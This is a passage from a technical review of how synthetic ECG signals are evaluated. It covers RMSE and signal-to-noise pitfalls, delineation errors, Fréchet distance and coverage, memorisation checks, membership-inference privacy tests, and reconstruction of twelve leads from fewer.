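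Paired generation also has a target, so *PPG2ECG* (2026) can compare each ECG generated from a pulse signal with the ECG that electrodes recorded at the same time. It counts a heartbeat as correct if the R peak is within 50 milliseconds of the real one. *CLEAR* allows 150 milliseconds, so a beat that is 100 milliseconds late would pass *CLEAR*'s test but fail *PPG2ECG*'s. The review *Generative Modeling for Physiological Signals* (2026) points out that even with a true target, a low error doesn't guarantee that a signal has kept rare events or clinically important shapes.

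When an ECG is generated from a diagnosis, many different outputs can be correct. PTB-XL has many recordings of inferior infarction, each with its own heart rate, wave heights and starting point, and a good generator could produce something like any of them. The output with the lowest average squared error against all of them would be their average, which would be close to a flat line because the beats start at different times.

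Papers report such errors anyway. *High-Fidelity Synthetic ECG Generation via Mel-Spectrogram Informed Diffusion Training* (Sahoo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) modifies SSSD-ECG to make a generator called MIDT-ECG, and reports an RMSE of 0.2015, about 5% lower than SSSD-ECG's 0.2114. Both models generate ECGs from diagnostic labels, and the paper doesn't say which real ECG each generated one was compared with. It may have been the recording that supplied the labels, but nothing would have made its heartbeats line up with the generated ones.

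The signal-to-noise ratios suggest that the beats didn't line up. They were −3.1 decibels for SSSD-ECG and −2.5 for MIDT-ECG. For two unrelated traces with the same energy and an average of zero, the expected squared error is the sum of their energies, or twice the energy of the real signal. That gives

$$10\log_{10}\tfrac{1}{2} \approx -3.0 \text{ decibels}$$

SSSD-ECG therefore scored about as well as a random real ECG of the same amplitude would have, and a flat line would have scored better than both models. The improvement to −2.5 is also hard to interpret, because a generator whose output was unrelated to the target could reach that score just by making every wave about 12% smaller.

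A baseline would help, and Sahoo and colleagues themselves recommend using the difference between one real ECG and another. If two patients with the same label typically differ by 0.21, a generator that also scores 0.21 is doing as well as it should. A much lower score would be a warning that the generator was copying its training data or flattening its waves.

DTW has the same problem when there is no target. In *FlowECG*, Bondar, Babenko and colleagues (2025) replaced the diffusion process in SSSD-ECG with a flow model. SSSD-ECG had the better DTW distance, 73.49 against 83.96, but FlowECG did better on two measures that compare whole collections. Bondar and colleagues don't say which real ECGs they used for the alignment, so it is unclear what the ten-point difference means. DTW did detect gross failures. When SSSD-ECG used 25 denoising steps instead of 200, its distance rose above 200.

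### Intervals and wave heights

Measuring the parts of each heartbeat provides a way to evaluate generated ECGs without a target signal. Software marks where each wave starts and ends (delineation) and calculates the intervals and wave heights. Researchers can then compare the distributions of these measurements in real and generated ECGs with the same diagnosis.

Gillette and colleagues did this for the healthy hearts in MedalCare-XL. They used the program ECGdeli to compare six timings and five wave heights in lead II of the simulated and real ECGs. The distributions coincided only for QRS duration. The simulated T wave height fell outside the clinical range, and the other nine features stayed within their clinical ranges but covered only part of them.

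The match in QRS duration is good evidence for the simulation, because that duration depends on how the electrical wave spreads through the modeled ventricles. The intervals before and after the QRS complex are weaker evidence, since the team drew them from distributions fitted to clinical recordings. Some of the narrowness was deliberate, because the simulated hearts had average rates of 50 to 90 beats per minute, which excludes slower and faster real hearts.

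The result also shows why a range check isn't enough. If a generator gave every ECG a PR interval of exactly 160 milliseconds, every interval would be within the normal range, but the output wouldn't include the variation among healthy people that a classifier needs in its training data.

A generator can match the distribution of each measurement separately and still produce impossible combinations. The QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, normally shortens as the heart speeds up. Doctors often correct for this by dividing the QT interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. A QT interval of 440 milliseconds corrects to a normal 402 at 50 beats per minute, but to a dangerously long 568 at 100 beats per minute. A generator could produce the right mix of heart rates and the right mix of QT intervals but pair them wrongly.

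Some teams use these measurements to accept or reject individual signals. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-RSI*, edit real ECGs to create training examples, for instance by lengthening the PR interval, and then measure the result again. If $f_k$ is the feature they want to change by $\Delta_k$, $S$ the original ECG and $S'$ the edited one, the error is

$$E_{\text{target}} = \left|\,[f_k(S') - f_k(S)] - \Delta_k\,\right|$$

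They also check how far other features have drifted. Suppose the request is to lengthen the PR interval by 60 milliseconds. If the software measures an increase of 57 milliseconds, the target error is 3 milliseconds. If the QRS complex has also widened from 90 to 94 milliseconds, its drift is 4 milliseconds. Both the target error and the drift have to stay within a tolerance.

A filter like this can discard most of what a generator produces. *Graph-Based ECG Synthesis with Activation-Consistency Certification and Diagnostics-Aware Morphology Curation* (Yoo, 2026) generated 2,000 ECGs with each of two versions of a simplified heart simulation. Only 578 and 658 passed. The main reasons for rejection were a T wave in lead II that didn't point upwards and a low score for how the heart reset. The ECGs that passed have upright T waves because the filter requires them, so we can learn little about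 the simulation from those T waves. The rule also suits healthy hearts better than diseased ones, since an inverted T wave can be a sign of disease.

### Relations between leads

The lead equations from the first section give an exact test. For a generator that produces all twelve leads separately, researchers can calculate $III - (II - I)$ at every time point and see how far the result is from zero. SSSD-ECG and FlowECG always pass this test because they calculate four of the limb leads from the others.

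Scaling the training data can break these equations. Russo and colleagues scaled every lead to a standard deviation of one. Because this divides leads I, II and III by different numbers, lead III no longer equals II minus I, even in a real ECG. It also removes the absolute voltage, so nobody can tell whether an ST segment is 0.1 millivolts too high. Software can reverse the scaling for a real ECG if it saves each lead's original standard deviation, but a generated ECG has no original values to restore.

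No exact equation links the six chest leads to one another, so researchers look at correlations instead. The correlation between two leads $a$ and $b$ is

$$r_{ab} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

The correlation between two leads is 1 if they rise and fall together, −1 if one is an upside-down version of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Twelve leads form 66 pairs. Sahoo and colleagues calculated these correlations in real and generated ECGs, then averaged the absolute differences between the real and generated values. They compared SSSD-ECG with MIDT-ECG and with two versions that also received the patient's age or sex.

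| Generator | RMSE | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Average correlation error | Largest correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSSD-ECG | 0.2114 | −3.1 | 0.140 | 0.491 |
| SSSD-ECG with age | 0.2145 | −1.3 | 0.124 | 0.456 |
| SSSD-ECG with sex | 0.2846 | −4.6 | 0.267 | 0.899 |
| MIDT-ECG | 0.2015 | −2.5 | 0.042 | 0.108 |

MIDT-ECG reduced the average error in correlations between leads by 70%, but reduced RMSE by only 5%. During training, it compares spectrograms of the real and reconstructed signals as well as the signals themselves, point by point. The team credits the spectrogram comparison for the better agreement between leads. The correlation result is more convincing than the RMSE result because it doesn't require the generated beats to line up with a particular patient's.

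Comparing correlations between leads has limits, though. Fifteen of the 66 pairs involve only limb leads. In SSSD-ECG, all of these depend on just two generated leads, so one mistake can count many times. Correlation also ignores scale, so a chest lead with every wave twice the correct height would have the same correlations as a correct one. An average over all patients can also look right even if the generator gives patients with infarctions the pattern of healthy hearts, the largest group in PTB-XL.

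### Why averages miss a small ST change

Squared error can penalize a usually harmless delay more than the loss of a sign of a heart attack. Suppose an infarction raises the ST segment by 0.1 millivolts for 100 milliseconds of each beat, and a generated ECG leaves this out. With one reading per millisecond, the squared error summed over the beat is 100 × 0.1², or 1. If the ST segment is right but the QRS complex, drawn as a triangle 1 millivolt tall and 80 milliseconds wide, comes 10 milliseconds late, the sum is about 4.4.

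Measuring the ST segment itself is better, but its average can also be misleading. If 30 of 100 real patients have an elevation of 0.2 millivolts and the other 70 have none, the average is 0.06 millivolts. A generator that produced 100 ECGs, each with an elevation of 0.06 millivolts, would match that average, but none of its ECGs would reach the usual 0.1 millivolt threshold.

Comparing the full distribution would expose that error but could still miss elevations in the wrong places. A generator might raise the ST segment in V2 in some ECGs and V5 in others, each as often as in real patients, but never in the neighbouring leads that a blocked artery would affect together. Averaging a score across all twelve leads, as Bondar and colleagues did, makes this even harder to detect, because three leads account for only a quarter of the average.

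Averages can also hide complete failures. Sahoo and colleagues examined generated ECGs with unusually large errors and found that the models performed worst on slow heart rates and low voltages. Versions given the patient's age, body mass index or full demographic details had better signal-to-noise ratios than SSSD-ECG, but also more extreme failures.

### Errors in the measuring software

Interval and height measurements all depend on the software finding the right boundaries. Yoo trained networks to mark the waves in real ECGs with a normal rhythm. In the test with the most labelled recordings (555), the overlap between the marked and correct spans was about 0.87 for P waves and 0.91 for QRS complexes and T waves, where 1 is perfect. For a P wave lasting 100 milliseconds, an overlap of 0.87 could mean that the software marked the whole wave 7 milliseconds late or misplaced one end by 13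 milliseconds. An error of that size is enough to move a PR interval of 195 milliseconds across the 200 millisecond limit for atrioventricular block.

Using the same software on real and generated ECGs doesn't make these errors cancel. Random errors widen a distribution, and they are likely to be larger in noisy recordings from patients than in clean synthetic traces. Suppose PR intervals have a true standard deviation of 20 milliseconds in both groups. If the software's errors have a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds on real ECGs and 5 on generated ones, the measured spreads are

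$$\sqrt{20^2 + 15^2} = 25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{20^2 + 5^2} \approx 21$$

The generated hearts would then seem to vary less than the real ones even though they don't. Measurement errors can also make a generator's output look as varied as real data when it is less varied.

Wang and colleagues use the same program to measure an ECG before and after editing it. If the program consistently marks the end of the T wave too early, both measurements contain the error and the edit can still pass. A second program, or a cardiologist checking a sample by hand, could catch the error.

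ST-segment measurements are especially sensitive to timing errors because the segment starts where the steep QRS complex ends. In the triangular example, the voltage falls by 1 millivolt in 40 milliseconds. Software that marks the end of the complex just 4 milliseconds early would read 0.1 millivolts and report an ST elevation in a healthy heart. SSSD-ECG, FlowECG and MIDT-ECG all produce one point every 10 milliseconds, so a one-point error would add 0.25 millivolts. Measuring slightly later in the segment avoids most of the slope, provided the software does so in both real and generated ECGs.

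## Comparing whole collections of signals

A generator that only copies its training data can get a nearly perfect score on most measures that compare generated and real signals as whole collections. The best known, the Fréchet distance, also barely changes when a rare arrhythmia is missing from the output. But unlike pointwise error, these measures don't need a matching real recording for each generated one, and they can reveal a lack of variety that no single trace would show.

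### The Fréchet distance

The calculation usually starts with a trained neural network, which turns each signal into a list of $k$ numbers called features. The real collection has an average for each feature, $\mu$, and a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The generated collection has its own versions, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$. The distance is

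$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu - \hat\mu \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma + \hat\Sigma - 2(\Sigma\hat\Sigma)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations:

$$\text{FD} = (\mu - \hat\mu)^2 + (\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2$$

Suppose the feature is the PR interval, with an average of 160 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 20 in real ECGs. A generator with an average of 168 and the correct spread has a distance of 8², or 64. A generator with the correct average but a standard deviation of only 12 also has a distance of 64. The distance therefore can't distinguish a generator that makes every interval slightly too long from one that leaves out most of the unusual intervals.

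The formula also uses only averages and covariances. In the earlier example of 100 patients, 30 had an ST elevation of 0.2 millivolts and 70 had none, which gives an average of 0.06 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. Generated ECGs whose ST elevations followed a bell curve with that average and spread would have a distance of zero from the real ones, even though about a quarter of them would have an ST segment below the baseline, which none of the patients had.

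Tang and colleagues make the best case for using the distance on ECGs. Their version, the feature-based Fréchet distance, divides the result by $\sqrt{k}$. Its features come from a network they trained to fill in hidden pieces of ECGs from 98,513 people. One test compared several models that reconstruct an ECG from a recording of heart sounds. In the example they show, only one model put the R waves in the right places, and the others produced nearly flat lines. That model's distance was 0.216, and the others' ranged from 0.526 to 0.793. This is a real advantage over squared error, which can give a flat line a better score than a good heartbeat.

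However, Tang and colleagues split every recording into single leads before the calculation, so their distance can't detect leads that contradict one another. It also doesn't depend on which output belongs to which patient, so shuffling the reconstructed ECGs among the patients wouldn't change the score.

### Different features and small samples

Papers use the name "Fréchet distance" for different calculations. *PPG2ECG* takes its features from a network pretrained on ECGs. *Lightweight Multi-task CNN for ECG Diagnosis with GRU-Diffusion* (2025) summarises the signals with principal component analysis instead of a network. This analysis finds the weighted sums of the data points that vary most across the signals. An older Fréchet distance measures how far apart two individual curves are. Speziale, Lomoio and colleagues (2026), in *A Usable GAN-Based Tool for Synthetic ECG Generation in Cardiac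 Amyloidosis Research*, plan to use a distance of this kind to compare single heartbeats.

Scores from different sets of features aren't comparable. Doubling every feature would quadruple the distance without changing a single ECG.

The distance also depends on the number of signals. Two samples from the same source have slightly different averages by chance, so the distance between them is above zero. For two samples of $n$ signals, the first term of the formula alone has an expected value of $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n$, which is 6.7% of the total variance with 30 signals and 0.04% with 5,000. The covariance matrix is even harder to estimate, because 30 signals can vary in at most 29 independent directions, however many features there are. *SE-Diff* (2025), which describes an ECG diffusion model, calculates its metrics from 100 generated waveforms per setting.

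GenECG, the collection of photographed paper ECGs, has both problems. Bodagh and colleagues compared 30 photographs of real paper ECGs with the 30 rendered images from their last reader test and got a distance of 222. The distance was 347 when the same 30 rendered ECGs lacked the visual imperfections. They conclude that the imperfections made the images more realistic. That is surely right, but the scores support little else.

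The features came from InceptionV3, a network trained on everyday photographs. Its standard version shrinks each picture to 299 by 299 pixels and produces 2,048 features. Even if the printout filled the whole picture, an ST elevation of 0.1 millivolts would be only about one and a half pixels high. The score therefore mostly reflects paper, lighting and background. That is reasonable for GenECG, whose heartbeats are all real, but it would make the score a poor test of generated waveforms.

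With 30 images, at least 2,019 of the 2,048 possible directions show no variation. The distance between two sets of 30 real photographs would therefore also be well above zero. Bodagh and colleagues don't report that distance, so readers can't tell how close a score of 222 is to what real photographs would get. They report a significant difference between the two scores, but they don't explain in their methods what they repeated to get a spread of about 10 around each.

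### How a rare arrhythmia can vanish

Speziale and colleagues describe a collection of heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, 82.77% of them normal. Only 803 beats, or 0.73%, belong to one class of fusion beats, in which two electrical impulses merge. A GAN with mode collapse could stop producing that class entirely.

For a simplified example, take one feature on which all other beats have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the fusion beats are centred at 5 with the same spread. The real collection then has an average of 0.0365 and a standard deviation of 1.087. A generator that produces no fusion beats has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance is

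$$0.0365^2 + 0.087^2 \approx 0.009$$

A generator that kept every fusion beat but made all values 0.1 too high would score 0.01, slightly worse than one that left out fusion beats entirely, even though a cardiologist might never notice such a small shift.

Coverage measures this kind of loss more directly. Around each real signal $x_i$, the software draws a neighbourhood whose radius $r_i$ is the distance to that signal's fifth-nearest real neighbour (the number varies between papers). Coverage is the share of real signals with at least one generated signal in their neighbourhood:

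$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_j d(x_i, \hat{x}_j) \le r_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, total coverage could fall by at most 0.73 percentage points, which is easy to miss. Coverage of the fusion beats alone would fall to zero or nearly zero, so researchers need to calculate coverage separately for each diagnosis.

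Even that can fail for the rarest diagnoses. If a test set has only two posterior infarctions, most of each one's five nearest neighbours are other kinds of ECG. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to include them, so a generated healthy trace may fall inside it and count as covering the infarction.

Speziale and colleagues plan a similar measure for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. For each type of ECG abnormality, they would generate 10,000 beats and count the real beats that have a synthetic beat within the 95th percentile of distances between real beats. If that percentile is calculated from all pairs of real beats, rather than from each beat and its nearest neighbour, the limit is so loose that nearly every real beat would count as covered. Their tool trains a separate GAN for each class, which prevents a class from disappearing, but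 rare forms within it can still be lost.

Sahoo and colleagues report that their ECG generators still underrepresented second-degree atrioventricular block and other rare patterns, probably because PTB-XL has so few examples of them.

### When the scores disagree

In *EMGFlow*, Jiang, Dai and Han (2026) trained a flow model to generate recordings of the electrical activity of muscles as people made 40 different hand gestures. They then used guidance to strengthen the effect of the gesture label. The strongest setting multiplied that effect by 2.5, slightly more than the 2.2 in the heart-sound generator described earlier.

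A classifier trained on real recordings scored the output. As guidance increased, it recognised the intended gesture more often. The Inception Score, which rewards confident classifications spread over many classes, also rose, but the Fréchet distance got steadily worse.

With extra guidance, precision (the share of generated signals that lie close to real ones) rose, but coverage fell. The output had become more typical of each gesture and less varied, so it was easier to classify, but its spread moved further from that of real data. When Jiang and colleagues trained new classifiers on generated signals, the signals generated without extra guidance worked best. Reduced variety could also explain part of SSSD-ECG's high AUROC with a classifier trained on real ECGs.

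The usual calculation of the Fréchet distance does not use the labels, so if a generator swapped the labels of two diagnoses, the distance for the whole collection would stay the same. Jiang and colleagues found a milder case when they tried a simpler way of feeding the gesture label into their model. The distance hardly changed (2.12 instead of 2.03, p = 0.07), but the share of signals that the classifier recognised fell significantly, from 76.2% to 73.6%.

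Even two measures of variety can conflict. Recall reverses the coverage calculation and measures how many real signals fall in the neighbourhood of a generated one. A generated signal far from the others has a large neighbourhood, which may include many real signals by accident. Of the three designs that Jiang and colleagues compared, the worst had the highest recall (0.940, against 0.913 for the best design) but the lowest coverage (0.589, against 0.670).

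### A trained discriminator as the reader

Researchers can also use software for the real-or-synthetic test. They train a new network, the discriminator, on some of the real and generated signals, labeled as such, and test it on the rest. The discriminator inside a GAN isn't suitable because the generator was trained to produce signals that this discriminator classifies as real.

A trained discriminator is usually much stricter than a cardiologist. The cardiologists in the tests above had no practice round with the answers shown, while a discriminator may learn from thousands of answered examples. It also processes every measurement at full precision. On the screen described for the Brugada test, one pixel covered 25 microvolts. Suppose a generator adds a regular ripple of just 1 microvolt to a ten-second trace with 1,000 points per second, against random noise of 20 microvolts. If the noise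 is independent from point to point, a detector that knows the ripple's frequency and timing can add up the evidence over the whole trace:

$$d' = \frac{1}{20}\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000}{2}} \approx 3.5$$

That corresponds to an accuracy of about 96%. Real noise is harder to analyse and the heartbeat interferes, but the example shows how a network could identify nearly every fake from something no doctor could see.

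A discriminator may tell real signals from synthetic ones by detecting a different filter or a rounding error that has no effect on diagnosis, though a classifier trained on the signals could still learn that difference. If the discriminator can't tell the signals apart, it may be too small or have been trained on too few examples.

Real data can look synthetic by this test too. In *MarathonTS*, Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) compared 30 ways of generating long series of hourly data, such as electricity use, traffic and air pollution. They held back the most recent real data and scored it as if another generator had produced it. The held-back data did no better than most of the generators on 20 combinations of a measure and a reference set. These included a trained discriminator's score against both the training data and the real data that followed it.

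One possible explanation is that some measures are insensitive, or that the held-back series may be too short for a stable score. Real data also changes over time, so the output of a generator fitted to last year's traffic can resemble that traffic more closely than this year's real traffic does. ECGs from a new hospital could differ from the training data in the same way, because the machines and patients are different.

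Like pointwise error, these scores need a baseline that compares real recordings with other real recordings. Jiang and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance between their real training and test recordings, and it was smaller than the distance for any of their generators. If synthetic recordings score better than real ones from new patients at the same hospital, the next step is to check whether the generator copied its training data.

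### Copies of the training data

An exact copy of the training set has a Fréchet distance of zero from that set and complete coverage, and a discriminator can't distinguish it from the original. But the copy adds no new patients, waveforms or combinations of signs.

When Jiang and colleagues duplicated the real training data as a control, a classifier's average accuracy on one dataset rose from 73.05% to 74.84%, presumably because the classifier had more training steps. With signals from their generator, accuracy reached 78.26%, so the generated signals added something beyond the larger number of examples.

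Diffusion models have a built-in reason to copy. If a network minimised the training error perfectly, its estimate of the clean signal behind a noisy trace $x_t$ would be a weighted average of the training recordings $x_i$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i \rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal's power that remains at step $t$. When the noise is heavy, many recordings have similar weights and the estimate is a blend of them. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the closest recording, and the software ends up reproducing that recording. Networks produce new signals only because they fall short of this perfect solution. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that high-capacity models can approach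 this solution. It also cites experiments in which diffusion models exposed more training data than GANs did.

Generative models can copy a large share of their training data. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* (2025) cites a study in which models trained on a small set of blood-vessel images leaked 59% of it, while those trained on a larger set of knee scans leaked 33%. The same paper lists repeated training examples, long training and very specific captions as causes of copying. In an ECG collection, a combination of diagnoses that only one patient has could act as a very specific caption.

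The usual check for copying is to measure the distance from each generated signal to its nearest training recording, then compare that with the distance for real recordings that the generator never used. Varshavskiy and colleagues tested this check on deliberate copies. The table gives the median distance to the training data as a multiple of the distance for unused real data. A low number suggests copying.

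| Data | Relative distance to training data |
|---|---|
| Copy with slight noise (0.05 standard deviations) | 0.07 |
| Copy with moderate noise (0.25) | 0.35 |
| Copy with heavy noise (0.5) | 0.69 |
| Real series with half replaced by training data | 0.74 |
| The 30 generation methods | 0.73 to 1.32 |
| Most recent real data | 0.88 |

The check detects exact copies and those with slight or moderate noise. It misses heavily disguised copies. It also misses a series that is half copied, because the median does not show what happens in the other half. An alternative that counted "near copies" failed even when the whole series was copied exactly. In three of the nine datasets, nearly all the recent real data already counted as near copies, so the count could not distinguish the copied series from real data.

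Point-by-point distances can also miss a copied ECG that is slightly shifted in time, so researchers should align the beats first or measure the distance between features.

### Guessing who was in the training set

A generator can breach privacy without copying a training record exactly. In membership inference, an attacker who has someone's ECG tries to work out whether it was in the training data. If the generator was trained only on patients with Brugada syndrome, a correct guess that the ECG was included reveals the person's diagnosis.

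*Synthetic Survival Data Generation for Heart Failure Prognosis Using Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes a simple attack on tables of patient records. The team took equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training set, measured each one's distance to the nearest synthetic record, and guessed that the closer half came from the training set.

An attack's average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose there are 500 training patients and 500 others, and the generator copied the signals of 50 training patients exactly but reveals nothing about the rest. An attack that guesses who was in the training data would be right only 52.6% of the time, which looks safe. But an attacker who flagged only people with an exact match would be right about all 50.

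Wang and Rahmani (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, avoid this problem by fixing the false-positive rate before they measure how many members an attack finds. They tested networks that turn ECGs into features, not generators. Leakage was worst for small or single-institution patient groups, and much weaker with larger and more varied data. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that such generators preserve privacy. Neither result gives much reason to expect that a GAN trained on 21 people would protect their privacy.

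Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy approaches the question from both sides. For a real set $R$ and a synthetic set $S$, it is

$$\text{AA}(R,S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr[d_{RS} > d_{RR}] + \Pr[d_{SR} > d_{SS}]\right)$$

where $d_{RS}$ is the distance from a real signal to the nearest synthetic one, $d_{RR}$ is the distance to the nearest other real one, and the other two terms start from a synthetic signal. A value of 0.5 means that the sets are well mixed. A value near 1 means that they are easy to separate, and a value near 0 means that each signal has a close match in the other set, as copies would. Researchers often calculate it for unused patients and for training patients, then subtract. If the results are 0.50 and 0.30, the difference of 0.20 is a sign of memorisation.

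Sahoo and colleagues published one of the few such measurements for ECG generators, using SSSD-ECG and their own variants of it:

| Generator | Membership inference risk | Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SSSD-ECG | 0.0099 | 0.0047 |
| SSSD-ECG with age | 0.0045 | 0.0178 |
| SSSD-ECG with sex | 0.0036 | 0.0026 |
| MIDT-ECG | 0.0081 | −0.0009 |

The paper says that MIDT-ECG scored lowest on both measures, but two other versions had a lower membership inference risk. The version with age has less than half of SSSD-ECG's risk on one measure but nearly four times its score on the other.

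They give no formula for either measure. The second column must be a difference of the kind just described, because an accuracy can't be negative. If they calculated it with the 2,203 recordings in their test set, chance alone would shift each value by roughly 0.01, so the four generators can't be ranked from these data. The small values suggest that no generator copied PTB-XL on a large scale, but the generators could still have copied recordings from a few patients, most likely those with rare diagnoses.

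Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee privacy, and suggest differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one patient can affect the generator. This reduces the risk but may not remove it. In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim (2025) attacked synthetic health and financial records using only the synthetic data. The attack found clusters in the data and treated the area around each as a likely location of real records. It revealed some information about which records were in the training data, even when the generator had used differential privacy.

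## Generated signals compared with the same patient's real recording

Paired generation turns one signal from a patient into another, such as a smartwatch's single lead into twelve leads or a PPG pulse signal into an ECG. The main danger is that the output can look real without matching the patient's actual signal. Cardiologists can rarely distinguish an ECG generated from a pulse signal from a real one, yet in one comparison, such ECGs had almost no point-by-point relation to real ECGs recorded from the same patients at the same time. A doctor will read the output as a record of that patient's heart, so a convincing error could lead directly to a wrong diagnosis.

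Pairing also allows a stricter test than the ones above, in which researchers withhold a real recording from the generator and check whether the output agrees with that recording.

### What the input has to contain

A generator computes its output from the input signal and, in some designs, random noise. Lomoio, Veltri and Guzzi (2026), in *BiMa-ECGSR*, point out that any diagnostic information in the output must therefore have been in the input already. In symbols, let $D$ be the patient's disease, $X$ the input, $U$ the noise and $\hat{Y} = g(X, U)$ the generated ECG. Then

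$$I(D; \hat{Y}) \le I(D; X)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose two patients have identical traces in lead I, and one of them has a scar that shows only in V3. The generator receives the same input for both, so it has no way to give the scar to the right person.

Training adds knowledge only about people in general, so a V3 generated from a patient's lead I shows what V3 tends to look like in people with that lead I.

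How much this matters depends on how much the leads overlap. The review *Reconstruction of 12-lead ECG* describes an analysis in which three leads accounted for 99.12% of the information in all twelve. But the analysis fitted a separate formula to each patient, and the percentage doesn't measure how much diagnostic information the three leads contain. A change that matters for diagnosis, such as 0.1 millivolt in the ST segment, can be a tiny part of the signal. Presacan, Dorobanţiu and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating the feasibility of 12-lead electrocardiogram reconstruction from limited leads* that the overlap also shrinks in people with heart disease.

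Formulas fitted to one patient need an earlier twelve-lead ECG from that patient, which supplies some of the information missing from the input leads. In the review, ECGs generated from three or four leads had average correlations with the real ECG of 0.983 to 0.994 when the formulas were fitted to the patient, and 0.926 to 0.963 when the formulas were meant to work for everyone.

Youssef and Singla (2026), in *Pathology-Aware Multi-View Contrastive Learning for Patient-Independent ECG Reconstruction*, explain the difference with a simple model of the body:

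$$\Phi(t) = A(s)\,v(t) + \epsilon$$

Here $v(t)$ is the heart's electrical activity in three dimensions, $\Phi(t)$ is the set of voltages on the skin and $\epsilon$ is noise. The matrix $A(s)$ depends on the patient's anatomy $s$, including the shape of the chest and the angle of the heart. A generator meant for everyone isn't given $s$, so it learns an average over many bodies. Youssef and Singla expect V3 and V4 to lose the most detail, since anatomy affects them most.

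They tried to recover the detail by training a second network to summarise the input in 128 numbers, so that ECGs with the same diagnosis have similar summaries. Their average error fell from 0.092 to 0.082 millivolts. The summary can't reduce the uncertainty about the missing leads, although they write that it does, because the network computes it from the same input. The improvement must come from better use of information that was already there.

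V3 also stood out in other studies. *Deep learning model for ECG reconstruction reveals the information content* (Gradowski and Buchner, 2025) trained 25 versions of one network on different sets of leads. V3 was the hardest chest lead to predict from a single limb lead, and the most useful one to add to leads I and II. *AI-enhanced reconstruction of the 12-lead electrocardiogram via 3-leads* (Mason, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) found the same with a much larger set of 627,842 ECGs. Its network explained 54% of the variation in the missing chest leads when it had leads I and II, and 73% when it also had V3.

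### The average ECG or a plausible one

When several ECGs are consistent with the input, training a generator to minimise squared error leads it to produce their average. A diffusion model run over many steps instead produces one of the plausible ECGs.

Suppose 100 patients have identical traces in lead I. Twenty of them have an ST elevation of 0.2 millivolts in V3, and the other 80 have none. The average is 0.04 millivolts, which is below the usual 0.1 millivolt threshold, so a generator that outputs the average would make all 100 look healthy. A generator that draws samples would show the full elevation in about 20 patients, but they would be randomly distributed among the 100.

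| Output | Average squared error (mV²) | Real elevations shown | False elevations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0064 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Sample | 0.0128 | About 4 of 20 | About 16 of 80 |

A sample from the correct distribution always has exactly twice the expected squared error of the average. If $V$ is the variance of the true value given the input, the average has an expected squared error of $V$. The sample varies around the average as much as the true value does, which adds another $V$.

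As a collection, though, the samples look realistic. One in five has an ST elevation, as in the real patients, so they could pass a real-or-synthetic test and have a Fréchet distance near zero. Those tests would favour this generator even though it gave 16 healthy people a sign of a heart attack.

Drawing many samples for the same patient would help, because the doctor could see how uncertain an elevation was if it appeared in, say, only a fifth of them. The doctor can't see this from a single sample. Lomoio and colleagues suggest using diffusion models to measure uncertainty this way, but haven't tested it.

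A generator can also produce signals that look realistic but have values too close to the average. Presacan and colleagues trained a GAN on normal ECGs from PTB-XL to generate the missing leads from lead I alone, or from leads I and II. The GAN received no random noise as input, and its training rewarded realism and penalised differences from the real signal. The generated ECGs looked natural, but their chest-lead amplitudes varied much less than those of real ECGs. The GAN overestimated the height of small R waves and underestimated that of tall ones.

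In lead V3, the real height of the R wave accounted for 92% of the variation in the GAN's error ($R^2 = 0.92$). This figure would have been 100% if the GAN had given every patient the same R wave, since the error would then depend only on the real R-wave height. For a generator that always outputs the best average, the figure equals one minus the share of real variation that the generator predicts. By that formula, the GAN predicted only about 8% of the variation in R-wave height between patients.

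Presacan and colleagues argue that errors shouldn't depend on the real amplitude. But even a model that predicts the best possible average will make errors that do, unless its input fully determines the amplitude. The dependence therefore looks more like a sign of missing information than of poor training. The height of the R wave in lead I explained 49% of the variation in V3 in the generated ECGs, compared with only 4% in the real ones, because the GAN had little other information to predict V3 from. Presacan and colleagues conclude that the method is unsuitable for clinical use.

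### Twelve leads from one, two, three or four

Lomoio and colleagues also used lead I from PTB-XL, and the chest leads they generated had a median correlation of 0.919 with the real ones. The two results are compatible because correlation ignores amplitude, and Lomoio and colleagues had scaled every lead to the same standard deviation, which removes the amplitude differences that the GAN failed to predict. Correlation over a whole recording can also depend mostly on the QRS complex, as *BeatFlow-ECG* (2026) notes, so a high value doesn't guarantee a correct P wave or ST segment.

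BiMa-ECGSR comes in two versions with nearly the same network, one trained to output the average and one a diffusion model. With lead II as input, the median correlations with the real leads were:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.914 |
| Diffusion, one step | 0.903 |
| Diffusion, six steps | 0.862 |
| Linear filter | 0.784 |

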